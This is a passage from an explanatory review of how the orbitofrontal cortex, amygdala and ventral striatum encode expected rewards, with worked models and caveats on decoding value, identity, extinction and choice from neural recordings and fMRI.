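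Some of the identity signal may be specific to smell. The OFC has direct connections with the primary olfactory cortex, and Howard and Kahnt suggest that it may form expectations about odours more readily than about other things. Identity is also present at an earlier stage of processing, in the insula, where *Tastes and retronasal odours evoke a shared flavour-specific neural code* found patterns that tastes shared with the odours that accompany them. But the OFC can also represent expected things that have no smell. In *Evidence for model-based encoding of Pavlovian contingencies in the human brain*, participants saw abstract pictures that followed one another in a learned order. A classifier trained on responses to the second picture could identify it from activity in the central OFC while the first was on the screen. The participants had no particular reason to want the second picture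 for its own sake, so decoding an identity shows what someone expects, but not whether they want it.

### Identity prediction errors

People have to update which reward they expect when the reward changes. Howard and Kahnt studied this in 23 hungry participants who chose between two symbols. At any time, one symbol led to the strong version of an odour, such as strawberry, and the other led to the weak version of the same odour. After 9 or 12 trials, the rule changed without warning. In a *value reversal*, the symbols swapped the strong and weak versions. In an *identity reversal*, both symbols switched to the other odour, such as potato chips, but the same symbol still led to the strong version.

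An identity reversal should produce almost no reward prediction error, because the new odour is as pleasant as the old one. But it does produce an *identity prediction error*, a mismatch between the reward that was expected and the one that arrived. Howard and Kahnt gave savoury odours an identity of 0 and sweet odours an identity of 1, and modelled learning as

error = I − E

new E = E + α × error

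where I is the identity of the odour received, E is the expected identity, and α is the learning rate. If E is 0.9 and a savoury odour arrives, the error is −0.9. With a learning rate of 0.5, E falls to 0.45, and a second savoury odour brings it down to 0.225.

Activity in the midbrain, where the dopamine cells are, rose with the size of the identity error, ignoring its sign. It also rose when an odour was better than expected. Averaged over the whole midbrain region, the response to identity errors was borderline (p = 0.050), although clusters within the region passed a corrected threshold. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.)

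Howard and Kahnt found evidence that the "identity" errors were not small value errors caused by one odour being slightly more pleasant than the other. If they were, a participant who preferred the sweet odour should respond more to a switch from savoury to sweet and less to the reverse switch, so the two responses should be negatively correlated across participants. The correlation was positive (0.49), and neither response was related to differences in the pleasantness ratings.

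The midbrain response was larger in participants whose lateral OFC patterns changed more after an identity reversal (r = 0.48). A weaker relationship also held from trial to trial within participants. We would expect this if the midbrain signal updated the expectations encoded in the OFC, but both responses could also depend on something else, such as how closely the participant was paying attention.

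Later work addressed part of that problem. A signal of surprise alone would be the same whether strawberry replaced potato chips or potato chips replaced strawberry. Kahnt reports that midbrain patterns in people, and the activity of groups of dopamine neurons in rats, differed between the two cases. The orbitofrontal cortex also seems to influence the midbrain signal, as the title *Midbrain signaling of identity prediction errors depends on orbitofrontal cortex networks* states. This makes sense because the brain must have an expectation before it can detect that the expectation was wrong.

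### When two expectations compete

These experiments don't show whether a person's expectation of which reward is coming affects what they do. *Identity-specific reward expectations in orbitofrontal cortex guide goal-directed choices* (Witkowski, Henein and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 30 people who had fasted for at least four hours. Each participant had two food odours, such as orange and popcorn, that they could tell apart and liked about equally.

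On the first day, participants learned in the scanner that two abstract symbols predicted one odour and two others predicted a second. By the second run, they predicted the odours with 100 per cent accuracy. They then played a game outside the scanner in which they chose between two planets and searched the chosen one for food. Three planets supplied one odour and three the other.

The second session came 1 to 14 days later. After some reminders, participants played the game in the scanner, but now two of the symbols appeared for two seconds before each choice, followed by a two-second gap. Nobody had told them that the symbols would appear. The two symbols predicted the same odour on *aligned* trials and different odours, such as orange and popcorn, on *competing* trials. Participants received no odours until the end of each run, so they could not learn anything new from a trial's outcome.

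The planets appeared after the symbols, on the left or right at random, so participants looking at the symbols could not yet know which button they would press. Any information about the expected odour decoded at that point could not have come from a plan to move the left or right finger.

On aligned trials, participants tended to choose planets with the odour that the symbols predicted, even though the symbols were unrelated to what the planets offered. On competing trials, they chose the first odour 46.7 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from 50 per cent.

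Witkowski and colleagues made templates for the two odours from the first day's scans and compared them with the response to the symbols on aligned trials in the second session. In the left lateral OFC, the response was more similar to the template for the predicted odour than to the other template (corrected p = 0.033). The expected reward could therefore be decoded before the participant chose.

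But the symbols were the same in both sessions, so the decoder could have been recognising their shapes. To test this, the researchers made a separate template for each symbol and used it only on trials without that symbol, so a template from one orange symbol had to match the response to the other. This cross-decoding still worked in the lateral OFC (p = 0.014), though the test was not fully independent because the researchers had chosen the voxels by their performance on the same aligned trials.

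In the original analysis, decoding was much stronger in the visual cortex than in the OFC, with t-statistics (the average score divided by its standard error) of 6.46 and 3.12. Under cross-decoding, the visual cortex's t-statistic dropped to 0.44. Without this test, choosing the brain region with the best decoding would have produced a detector of symbols rather than expected reward.

### Predicting the choice

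Witkowski and colleagues used competing trials to test whether expectations are related to choices. In the voxels they had found using aligned trials, activity on competing trials was more similar to the template for the odour the participant went on to choose, both in the original analysis (p = 0.009) and with cross-decoding (p = 0.018).

The result depended somewhat on how the researchers defined the region. When they chose the voxels using 29 participants and tested those voxels on the thirtieth, repeating this for each participant, the original analysis became marginal (p = 0.054) and cross-decoding remained just significant (p = 0.038). The p-values correspond to one-sided tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction. This is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction, but two-sided values would be twice as large, and neither result from the stricter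 method would then be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. A separate searchlight through the lateral OFC found a cluster that predicted choice and remained significant after correction (p = 0.015).

The region that encodes the expected odour and the region that predicts the choice overlapped moderately, though well above chance (0.56 on a scale from 0 for no shared voxels to 1 for identical sets). Witkowski and colleagues themselves say that the two may only partly coincide. Charbonneau and Rich, however, treat them as the same region and see this as evidence that expectations shape choices.

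Small differences in liking do not seem to explain the decoding. On competing trials, participants tended to choose the odour they rated as more pleasant, but decoding was not significantly better in people whose ratings differed more. Attention is harder to rule out, because a participant who happened to look longer at the orange symbol might both expect orange more strongly and be more likely to choose it, without the expectation causing the choice.

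The group result is also weak evidence about any single trial. Dividing a t-statistic by the square root of the number of participants gives the size of an effect relative to the variation between people. For the main choice result, this is 2.51/√30, or about 0.46. If participants' average scores were normally distributed, about a third of participants would score below zero, meaning that their patterns pointed, on average, to the odour they did not choose.

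Individual trials must be noisier still. Suppose each participant contributed 100 competing trials and all the variation between participants came from noise in those trials. The effect on a single trial would then be 0.46/√100 = 0.046 standard deviations, and the decoder would pick the right odour about 52 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by guessing. This is only a rough estimate, because Witkowski and colleagues report no accuracy for single trials, and real differences between people would raise the accuracy somewhat. Rich and Wallis could follow a single decision using electrodes in monkeys, but these fMRI results give no evidence that a scanner could do the same for the expected odour.

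### From expectation to action

Witkowski and colleagues also looked for the regions that connect the expectation of a reward, such as popcorn, to the choice. They focused on the nucleus accumbens, in the ventral striatum. Participants whose accumbens responded more to the symbols on aligned trials were more influenced by the symbols. Their choices were also easier to predict from the patterns in the lateral OFC.

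The researchers then used activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe that helps to compare possible actions, to decode which button the participant was pressing. They relabelled each press by the odour it would obtain, so a left press counted as "orange" on one trial and "popcorn" on another. They could then test whether a stronger expectation of orange in the OFC went with a stronger signal for the action that led to orange.

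It did so only when the accumbens was more active than usual. On trials with low accumbens activity, there was no significant relationship. Witkowski and colleagues found no such effect, after correction, in the other subcortical regions they tested in its place, including the amygdala and hippocampus. They suggest that the accumbens amplifies the influence of the expectation on the action. Their evidence is correlational, because they did not alter accumbens activity to see whether the link changed.

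They found no significant decoding of the expected odour in the amygdala, which was surprising because other experiments suggest that it stores memories of specific rewards. If the amygdala links each reward to a particular cue, showing two symbols at once may have blurred its activity patterns, whereas the lateral OFC is known to combine information from several cues. The coarse resolution of fMRI could also explain the result.

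### Identity in single neurons

Recordings from rats avoid some of these problems. *Orbitofrontal neurons acquire responses to ‘valueless’ Pavlovian cues during unblocking* relies on *blocking*, in which animals learn little about a new cue if an older cue already predicts the reward. Changing the reward when the new cue appears gives the animal something to learn. One new cue came with a larger number of rewards, and another came with a different flavour of no greater value.

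OFC neurons came to respond to both cues, and more strongly than to a blocked cue. Their responses to the cues also correlated with their responses to the rewards. The flavour cue added no value, so neurons that encoded only value should not have come to respond to it. This supports McDannald and colleagues' suggestion that OFC neurons encode features of rewards, although it doesn't show that the same neurons never encode value.

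In *Orbitofrontal neurons signal reward predictions, not reward prediction errors*, Stalnaker, Liu and colleagues (2018) switched either the number or the flavour of the rewards that rats received. They concluded that OFC firing reflected the rats' predictions rather than the errors in those predictions. That fits the human results, in which the lateral OFC represented the expected reward's identity and the midbrain responded to errors. In *Cracking and Packing Information about the Features of Expected Rewards*, Shimbo, Takahashi and colleagues (2024) cite their earlier finding that the timing and size of a reward also had separable effects on single OFC neurons.

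Reward identity can also be hard to decode when an animal has no current use for it. In *Orbitofrontal cortex spontaneously recovers latent information about outcomes upon devaluation*, Hart, Bahena and Schoenbaum (2025) recorded OFC neurons while rats learned which response to make to each odour. The rewards had different flavours, but the rats could respond correctly without knowing them. With training, the activity came to represent mainly what the task required, and the flavour information became latent. It returned without further training once the rats had eaten their fill of one flavour, which made the difference between the rewards matter again. If a decoder finds no sign of flavour in a well-trained rat, the OFC may therefore still hold that information.

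## What amygdala neurons reveal about learned cues

In most of the experiments so far, the animal or person already knew what the cues meant. Researchers have also recorded from the amygdala while animals were learning what a cue meant, and again after its meaning had changed. The value signal changes quickly when a cue's meaning changes, but a learned value can disappear from the signal while the brain still stores it.

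### How a cue acquires value

Signals about a cue and its outcome meet in the lateral nucleus of the BLA. *Context-Dependent Encoding of Fear and Extinction Memories in a Large-Scale Network Model* summarises the usual account, from experiments where a tone precedes a shock. Both signals reach the same neurons, and the connections that carry the tone signal strengthen when they are active while the neurons respond to the shock. After enough pairings, the tone alone can make these neurons fire. They then activate the central amygdala, which triggers fear responses.

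Something similar probably happens with rewards. *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom* reports neurons that encode subjective value in several amygdala nuclei, including the lateral nucleus, and suggests that visual cues may become linked to value mainly in the lateral nucleus.

The Rescorla–Wagner model, a classic theory of conditioning, reduces this learning to one number, V, the strength of the association between the cue and the outcome:

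new V = V + α(λ − V)

As in Howard and Kahnt's model of identity learning, α is the learning rate. λ is the highest strength the outcome can support, and it is 0 if no outcome comes. With λ = 8 and α = 0.5, V rises from 0 to 4, 6 and 7 over three pairings. If the outcome then stops coming, V falls to 3.5, 1.75 and 0.875. In this model a cue has only one strength at a time, so a decoder that estimated V accurately would capture everything learned about the cue.

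### Reversing the meaning of an image

A neuron that fires when an animal sees an image that predicts a reward might be encoding the reward's value or just the image's appearance. In *The primate amygdala represents the positive and negative value of visual stimuli*, Paton, Belova and colleagues (2006) separated the two by pairing the same image with a reward at one time and something unpleasant at another.

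Two monkeys saw new abstract images. Each image disappeared, and after a short gap the monkey got a drink, a puff of air to the face, or nothing, depending on the image. The monkeys learned to lick the spout during the gap before a drink and to close their eyes before a puff. Then, without warning, the researchers swapped the outcomes of the drink image and the puff image.

Of the 196 neurons recorded throughout, 100 changed their firing when an image's value changed. Among those 100, 61 fired more when the image predicted a drink and 39 fired more when it predicted a puff. Many neurons also distinguished one image from another, but mostly while the image was on the screen. During the gap, their firing mainly reflected value, so the gap is the better time to decode value.

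The firing was unrelated to the licking and blinking themselves. Of the 61 positive neurons, 34 also fired more when the air-puff arrived, so the group wasn't simply detecting liquid. Responses to images that were never followed by liquid or an air-puff stayed the same when the other images swapped outcomes, which rules out a general change in the monkey's state.

In one example, a neuron's activity began to change 8 trials after a reversal, while the monkey's blinking changed after 18 trials and its licking after 22. Most neurons had no such lead, and on average neurons and behaviour changed within about one and a half trials of each other. Paton and colleagues infer that the monkey's behaviour depends on the whole population, including the slower cells, because the monkey would have learned faster if it could rely on the fast cells alone. An experimenter who can identify the fast cells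 might therefore detect a change in value several trials before the animal acts on it.

The reversal shows that the *change* in firing came from value, but the rest of the signal can still depend on what the image looks like. *An image computable characterization of the non conditioned linkage of visual drive* (Peter, Kim and DiCarlo, 2026) describes models that predict amygdala responses from the images alone. The models also predicted which images tended to drive sites associated with positive value and which tended to drive sites associated with negative value. A decoder could therefore assign a value to an unfamiliar image partly because of its appearance. Attention could also be confused with value, since *Amygdala neural activity reflects spatial attention towards stimuli promising reward or threatening* links amygdala activity to where a monkey is attending, for threats as well as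 rewards.

### Saving and spending

Amygdala neurons can also carry information about what an animal is about to do. Grabenhorst, Hernádi and Schultz (2012), in *Prediction of economic choice by primate amygdala neurons*, let two monkeys choose on each trial between drinking the juice they had accumulated and saving it with interest. The amount available on trial n was

xₙ = b(1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹)

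where b is the starting amount and q is the interest rate. At q = 2, the juice grew from b to 3b, 7b and 15b. At q = 0.7, it grew only to 1.7b, 2.19b and 2.53b. The monkeys saved for longer when the rate was higher, as one would expect if they were taking future rewards into account.

Of 329 neurons with task-related activity, 140 encoded value and 94 fired differently before a decision to save than before a decision to spend. Some did so before the two options appeared on the screen, when the monkey could not yet know whether to look left or right. Two-thirds of the responses that predicted the choice carried no detectable information about value.

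Spending brings juice immediately and saving does not, so a neuron that seemed to predict the choice might only have been responding to the expectation of juice. To test this, the researchers ran trials in which a small dot indicated which option the monkey should take. The monkeys' licking suggested that they expected juice about as much on these trials as when they chose freely. Of the 56 choice-predicting neurons tested in both conditions, 45 showed no difference in activity between saving and spending when the monkey was following instructions. Juice expectation could still explain the other 11.

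A decoder using one response at a time predicted the choice with 78 per cent accuracy on average, and combining 57 responses raised this to 91 per cent. The researchers had picked these responses for their ability to predict free choices, so a randomly chosen amygdala neuron would do worse.

The meaning of a neuron's firing could also change within a trial. In 33 neurons, firing encoded value first and the choice an average of 1.7 seconds later. An experimenter who trained a value decoder on the early period and applied it to the later one would mistake the choice for value.

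Later studies found further variables in the amygdala that a decoder could confuse with value. In *A view-based decision mechanism for rewards in the primate amygdala*, activity first encoded the value of a particular object and then encoded whether the monkey would choose the object it was looking at or the one it had looked at before. In *Primate amygdala neurons evaluate the progress of self-defined economic choice sequences*, Grabenhorst, Hernadi and Schultz describe responses that grew with each step towards a reward the monkey had decided to save for. These responses typically disappeared when the monkey followed an instructed sequence with a similar expected reward, so their growth did not simply reflect the reward getting closer.

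### What the BLA contributes when a reward arrives

The monkey recordings don't show whether the amygdala helps an animal learn which particular reward a cue predicts. In *A bidirectional corticoamygdala circuit for the encoding and retrieval of detailed reward memories*, Sias, Morse and colleagues (2021) tested this in rats by silencing the basolateral amygdala (BLA) for a few seconds at a time.

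The rats heard two sounds, each lasting two minutes. During one, they received sugar solution about every 30 seconds, and during the other they received food pellets. Calcium recordings showed that the BLA became active when a sound began and when a rat collected its reward, but not when a rat checked the food port and found nothing.

The BLA responded to the sounds even in the first session, before the rats could have learned much. In a control group that never received food with the sounds, this response was strong at first and faded over the following days, so it was probably a reaction to novelty. Without that group, an experimenter might have mistaken the first day's activity for learned value.

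The researchers then made BLA neurons in nine new rats produce a protein that silences the cells under green light. They switched the light on for five seconds at each reward. These rats still learned to go to the food port when they heard either sound. The rats then learned, with the light off, to press one lever for sugar and another for pellets.

The rats then took the two-lever test in which rats with BLA damage lose their selectivity, known as the *transfer test*. Neither lever earned anything while the sounds played. The measure for each lever was

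presses during the sound / (presses during the sound + presses before it)

so a rat that went from 6 presses a minute to 12 would score 0.67, and a rat that did not change would score 0.5. In ten control rats, a sound raised pressing mainly on the lever that had earned the same food. Sounds did not steer the choices of the rats whose BLA had been silent at each reward. The light was off during the test, so these rats had failed to store which food went with which sound. When the researchers silenced the BLA for the same length of time *before* the sounds in seven other rats, the selectivity was normal.

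The groups of male rats were small, and the main comparison was only moderately significant (p = 0.04). But silencing only the fibres that run from the lateral OFC to the BLA had the same effect in another experiment (p = 0.02). Sias and colleagues also blocked the path from the OFC to the BLA on one side of the brain during learning, and the return path on the other side during the test. This also disrupted the rats' choices. The result suggests that the OFC helps the BLA store the memory and that the BLA then sends it back to the OFC when the rat has to choose.

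The OFC gets only part of its value information this way. *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates* describes recordings from monkeys' OFC before and after damage to the amygdala on both sides. The damage weakened the OFC's encoding of expected reward but did not eliminate it.

The most useful result for reading an animal's wants is that rats with and without the specific memory approached the food port equally often. An observer who watched only the food port would have missed the difference in memory. It is less clear whether a decoder could find that difference in BLA activity. Sias and colleagues measured the combined glow of many neurons, which shows when the BLA is active but not which food the rat expects. According to *Amygdala-cortical collaboration in reward learning and decision making*, some BLA neurons respond selectively to particular foods, and brief releases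 of the neurotransmitter glutamate in the BLA precede the choice of the matching lever. How far groups of BLA neurons encode the specific reward during a decision is still an open question.

### When the outcome stops coming

If a tone keeps playing without the shock that used to follow it, a rat gradually stops freezing. Psychologists call this *extinction*. The Rescorla–Wagner model treats extinction as unlearning, with V falling back towards zero. *The computational nature of memory modification* notes that researchers now widely reject this view.

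They reject it because the fear comes back too easily. In *renewal*, a rat that lost its fear of the tone in one box freezes again when it hears the tone in the box where it first learned the fear. In *reinstatement*, a shock without any tone brings back the fear of the tone. In *spontaneous recovery*, the fear returns just because time has passed. Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues add rapid reacquisition in *Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction*, where an animal relearns an extinguished association faster than it first learned it. If V had returned to zero, relearning would take as long as the first time.

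*Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of pavlovian and instrumental extinction learning* (2021) concludes that extinction depends mainly on new inhibitory learning, which animals express mostly in the place where they learned it. The review covers learned fear as well as behaviour learned for rewards.

A simple way to write this down is

response = A − cE

where A is the original memory and E is the opposing one. The factor c is 1 in the place where extinction happened and 0 elsewhere. (PVLV likewise stores acquisition and extinction in separate layers.) If A = 8 and E = 7, a decoder trained on the animal's overall response gives 1 in the extinction box and 8 in another box. A cue that had never been worth more than 1 would also give 1 in the extinction box, so a single reading there cannot tell the two apart.

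### Fear neurons and extinction neurons

Recordings from mice show that the two opposing memories involve different cells. In *Switching on and off fear by distinct neuronal circuits*, Herry, Ciocchi and colleagues (2008) recorded 259 neurons in the basal nucleus, another part of the BLA. After the mice learned to fear a tone, 43 "fear neurons" responded to it more strongly. Extinction abolished this increase, and 35 "extinction neurons" began to respond to the tone instead. The extinction neurons changed one trial before the fear neurons did, and both changed before the mice stopped freezing.

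A week later, the tone still activated only the extinction neurons, as long as the mice were in the place where extinction had happened. When the researchers moved them back to the place where they had been shocked, the extinction neurons stopped responding, the fear neurons started again, and the mice froze, even though they had received no new shocks.

Temporarily inactivating the basal nucleus prevented the mice from switching between high and low fear, but did not remove the fear memory or stop them from expressing it. The basal nucleus therefore seems to select which memory controls behaviour, so a decoder placed there may show only which memory is currently in control.

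In *Longitudinal recordings of single units in the basal amygdala during fear conditioning* (2021), Lee, An and Choi followed 204 neurons in rats through three sessions of extinction. Fourteen extinction neurons responded to the tone after the first session but not after the second, even though the rats' fear continued to decline. The absence of an extinction signal therefore does not prove that extinction never happened. Eight other neurons kept responding to the tone after extinction, which could be a direct trace of the original memory. The evidence for these eight is weak, because the overall test for a change in their responses just missed significance (p = 0.056).

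A decoder trained on rewards might assign a positive value to a tone that has merely stopped predicting danger, because fear extinction involves amygdala neurons that respond to reward. In *Amygdala Reward Neurons Form and Store Fear Extinction Memory*, Kim, Tonegawa and Zhang trace the extinction memory to these neurons. A 2025 paper from the same laboratory, *Dopamine induces fear extinction by activating the reward-responding amygdala neurons*, identified dopamine as the signal that activates them.

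True erasure may be possible under special conditions. *Extinction-restraint intervention eradicates fear memory encoded in BLA engram cells* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a treatment that removes a fear memory from the BLA. The timing of extinction can matter too. *Updating appetitive memory during reconsolidation window* describes rats that had learned that a light predicted food. Extinction after a reminder of the light prevented spontaneous recovery, but only in rats that tended to turn towards the light.

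A low value readout therefore shows that a cue has little influence at that time and place. To find out whether the learned value is gone, an experimenter has to try to bring it back, for instance by changing the setting, waiting, giving the outcome without the cue, or retraining the animal and counting the trials. A value that doesn't return in one of these tests may still return in another. *Reversible Inactivation of the Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis Prevents Reinstatement* (Goode, Kim and Maren, 2015) reports that after a region closely connected with the amygdala was inactivated, rats' fear no longer returned after an unexpected shock but still returned when the setting changed.

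### Why fMRI shows less than electrodes

Paton and colleagues found no clear clusters of positive or negative neurons, so opposite changes can cancel out in an fMRI scan of the amygdala, as they can in the OFC. Suppose the firing rate of each of their 100 value neurons changes by two spikes per second when an image switches from predicting a puff to predicting a drink, with 61 going up and 39 going down. A decoder with access to individual neurons can use every change by assigning negative weights to the 39 neurons whose rates fall. The average rate across the neurons rises by only (61 × 2 − 39 × 2)/100 = 0.44 spikes per second.

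Comparing patterns across voxels helps only if the voxels contain different mixtures of cells. If each voxel held 10,000 value neurons scattered at random, the share of positive neurons would typically differ from the average by only about half a percentage point. This may partly explain why Witkowski and colleagues could not decode the expected odour from the human amygdala. Other fMRI studies have found value signals there, so the cancellation is incomplete.

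Extinction is probably even harder for a scanner to detect, because fear neurons and extinction neurons lie mixed together. Herry and colleagues used a chemical marker of recent activity to count active cells in the basal nucleus. They found about the same number, in the same places, in mice that had just heard a tone they still feared and in mice that had just heard an extinguished one.

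## Ventral striatal activity and forecasts of choice

In the amygdala and the OFC, opposite responses in neighbouring cells can prevent fMRI from detecting value. The ventral striatum also contains cells with opposite responses, but fMRI studies often find a clear response to reward there. Researchers have therefore used it to forecast what people will buy. However, wanting something is only one of several things that raise the signal.

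### Value or surprise

The ventral striatum receives information about expected rewards from the OFC and amygdala, and reward prediction errors from dopamine cells. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) describes an experiment in which dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of mice jumped after they drank water. Stimulating the dopamine fibres with light caused a similar jump, and the researchers could use this stimulation in place of water to study learning. fMRI can't cleanly separate the effects of this dopamine from those of value signals in the same tissue.

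A cue can cause a prediction error before any reward arrives, if it changes what the animal expects. In a simple model, the signal is

S = V + δ

where V is the value expected after the cue, and δ is V minus the value expected before it. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | Expected before cue | Expected after cue (V) | Prediction error (δ) | Signal (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good reward, no surprise | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
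| Modest reward, pleasant surprise | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Very good reward, slight disappointment | 10 | 8 | −2 | 6 |

The signal is the same each time, although the third reward is worth twice as much as the second.

Many experiments can't separate value from surprise because they show items in random order. If the items are worth 5 on average, a participant expects 5 before each one, so δ = V − 5 and S = 2V − 5. The signal then correlates perfectly with value, as it would if the region encoded only surprise. The experimenter can still use the signal to rank items within a session, but can't compare it directly across sessions with different averages. An item worth 6 would give a signal of 7 in this session and 3 in a session where the average item was worth 9.

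### Value or effort

Animals and people also try harder when more is at stake. In *Multivariate Neural Representations of Value during Reward Anticipation and Consummation* (Yan, Su and colleagues, 2016), participants saw how much money they could win or lose and then had to respond quickly to a target. They responded faster when the amount was larger, for both wins and losses. Activity in the ventral striatum before the response also depended on the amount. Yan and colleagues compare this with an earlier finding that the region became more active before both gains and losses when the outcome was uncertain. Strong activity there could therefore occur when someone is trying hard to avoid losing money.

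In *Separate Populations of Neurons in Ventral Striatum Encode Value and Motivation*, Bissonette, Burton and colleagues (2013) separated value from motivation in rats. As *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses* describes, one odour meant a large reward and another a small one. A third odour also meant a small reward, but the rat would get bitter quinine if it went to the wrong well. The threat gave the rat a reason to try harder without making the reward any better. A value neuron should therefore respond equally to the second and third odours, while a motivation neuron should respond more strongly to the third. Without the third odour, the two kinds of neuron would have looked the same. The study found both kinds, in separate populations.

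Activity in the ventral striatum doesn't by itself show whether a person is looking forward to a reward or reacting to one. Yan and colleagues cite one meta-analysis of 65 imaging studies that linked the region to the anticipation of rewards, and another of 35 studies that linked it to the size of rewards when they arrive. The second also found a signal for reward size in the medial prefrontal cortex, so both regions are good places to look for value.

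### Single neurons in the ventral striatum

Strait, Sleezer and Hayden (2015), in *Signatures of Value Comparison in Ventral Striatum Neurons*, recorded 124 neurons while two monkeys gambled for water. Each gamble was a partly coloured rectangle. The colour showed the size of the reward, and the size of the coloured part showed the probability of winning it. Two gambles appeared a second apart, and the monkey then chose one. The monkeys chose the gamble with the higher expected value (reward size times probability) 83 per cent of the time.

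In the half-second after the first gamble appeared, firing varied with the gamble's probability in 18 neurons and with its reward size in 18. Chance alone would produce about six of each, and slow drift in firing can make such counts misleading. A neuron that encodes value should change its firing in the same direction for a higher probability as for a larger reward. Across the population, the two responses correlated only weakly (0.24), so a decoder would need many of these neurons to estimate value well.

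The decoder would also have to account for the stage of the trial. When the second gamble appeared, the neurons tended to respond in opposite directions to the values of the two gambles. While the first gamble was on the screen, one example neuron fired more the better that gamble was. Once the second gamble had replaced it, the neuron fired less the better the first had been. A decoder trained on this neuron early in the trial and used one second later would rank the first gambles in reverse order. Strait and colleagues think the opposition reflects a comparison between the gambles.

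The strongest signal came after the choice, when 42 neurons encoded the reward the monkey had received. Half of them fired more for larger rewards and half fired less. The reward from the previous trial still affected 35 neurons when the next gamble appeared, about twice as many as encoded the new gamble's probability. A decoder that doesn't account for this carryover could confuse the last reward with the next one.

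Strait and colleagues also tested whether the neurons encoded prediction errors, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. If a monkey wins one unit of water on a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of winning, the prediction error is 0.8, but if the chance was 80 per cent, it is only 0.2. Neurons that encode prediction errors should therefore respond more strongly to the unlikely win. After the researchers accounted for the size of the reward, its probability had no significant effect on the response. This surprised them, as earlier studies had given mixed results. They suggest that error signals may appear in these neurons only when the animal has something to learn, and these monkeys were already well trained.

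Studies also disagree about whether ventral striatal neurons compare the values of options. Strait and colleagues discuss an experiment by Cai, Kim and Lee in which 20 per cent of these neurons encoded the sum of two options' values, but no more than expected by chance encoded the difference. A sum shows how good the situation is but not which option the animal prefers. Cai, Kim and Lee presented the options together, whereas Strait and colleagues showed them one at a time and suspect that this revealed a comparison hidden by the other design.

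*Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub* reports on 125 neurons from two monkeys, in a task where objects also appeared one at a time. One representative neuron behaved like the chosen value cells of the OFC, firing more for a more valuable object only if the monkey was about to choose it. This fits the finding by Witkowski and colleagues that linked the accumbens to the step from expectation to action.

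Value may be easier to decode from the ventral pallidum, which receives much of the accumbens's output, than from the accumbens itself. In *Ventral pallidum encodes relative reward value earlier and more robustly*, Ottenheimer, Richard and Janak (2018) gave rats two rewards that they liked a lot, but not equally. Neurons in the ventral pallidum distinguished the preferred reward sooner and more reliably than neurons in the accumbens did.

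### Optimistic and pessimistic cells

So far, we have treated value as a single number. A guaranteed reward of 4 and an even chance of 2 or 6 have the same average, but in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that the striatum distinguishes between them.

Their explanation comes from *distributional reinforcement learning*, a method in machine learning in which a system learns the whole range of possible rewards. It has many predictors, and each learns at one rate from good surprises and at another from bad ones:

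new V = V + α⁺ × error, if the error is positive

new V = V + α⁻ × error, if the error is negative

If the reward is equally likely to be 2 or 6, a predictor settles where the upward and downward changes balance:

α⁺(6 − V) = α⁻(V − 2)

A predictor that learns three times as fast from good surprises as from bad ones settles at 5, and one with the reverse bias settles at 3.

| Predictor | α⁺ : α⁻ | Always 4 | 2 or 6 |
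|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 1 : 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Neutral | 1 : 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Optimistic | 3 : 1 | 4 | 5 |

The gap between the optimist and the pessimist shows how uncertain the reward is.

Lowet and colleagues taught thirsty mice that two odours predicted nothing, two predicted 4 microlitres of water, and two predicted either 2 or 6 microlitres with equal probability. The mice licked about equally in anticipation of the certain and variable rewards, so their licking gave no sign that they valued one more than the other. The researchers then recorded 13,997 neurons from the striatum of 12 mice.

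The largest difference in the population's activity was between odours that predicted water and odours that did not. There was a smaller, separate difference between odours that predicted a certain reward and those that predicted a variable one. Cross-decoding confirmed this second difference, as a decoder trained to tell one certain odour from one variable odour did better than chance on the other pair. The signal was strongest in the lower, outer parts of the striatum, particularly the lateral shell of the accumbens. Some neurons tracked prediction errors when the water came, but they were fewer than the neurons that tracked expected value, and most were different cells.

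The main cells of the striatum fall into two classes, D1 and D2, named after their dopamine receptors. Lowet and colleagues recorded these cells with calcium imaging and manipulated them with light. They found that D1 cells mainly encode the upper end of the range of rewards and D2 cells the lower end. In their model, D1 cells hold optimistic predictions and fire more as those predictions rise, while D2 cells hold pessimistic predictions and fire less as those rise.

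This arrangement could mislead anyone who measures only average activity. Suppose a D1 cell fires at its predicted value and a D2 cell fires at 10 minus its predicted value. With no reward, they fire at 0 and 10. For a certain reward of 4, they fire at 4 and 6. For the variable reward, the D1 cell predicts 5 and the D2 cell predicts 3, so they fire at 5 and 7. The totals are 10, 10 and 12, so average activity would be the same for no reward and the certain reward, but higher for the variable one. In the mice, average firing did rise for the odours that predicted water, perhaps because D1 cells are more common. But it was also slightly higher for the variable reward than for the certain one, so an experimenter could mistake a riskier reward for a better one.

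Destroying the dopamine input disorganised the signal for the range of rewards but left the signal for average value intact. D1 and D2 cells also seem to learn differently. In Daw, Cao and colleagues (2025), *Learning dynamically regulates stimulus discrimination of ventral striatal D1 receptor expressing neurons*, mice learned within one session which cues led to a reward. D1 cells became more selective as the mice's behaviour did, while D2 cells changed only modestly. An experimenter who wants to know whether a mouse has learned a cue's value should therefore record from D1 cells if possible.

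### Forecasting purchases

Scanners can't separate D1 from D2 cells, but researchers can test whether the combined signal predicts what people do. In Knutson, Rick and colleagues (2007), *Neural Predictors of Purchases*, 26 adults shopped in an fMRI scanner. They saw a product, then its price, and then chose whether to buy it, with four seconds for each step. The 80 products were offered at a quarter of their retail price. Participants had $20 to spend in each of two sessions, and one randomly chosen decision per session was carried out. They bought about 30 per cent of the products.

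Accumbens activity rose with how much a participant liked the product, and it was higher for products they went on to buy, even before the price appeared. After the price appeared, activity before a purchase was higher in the medial prefrontal cortex and lower in the right insula. Knutson and colleagues associate the right insula with anticipated losses. As in Witkowski's experiment, positions on the screen were random, so a plan to press left or right could not explain the activity. The accumbens activity before the price appeared could still reflect surprise, because a product better than the average one on offer is also a pleasant surprise.

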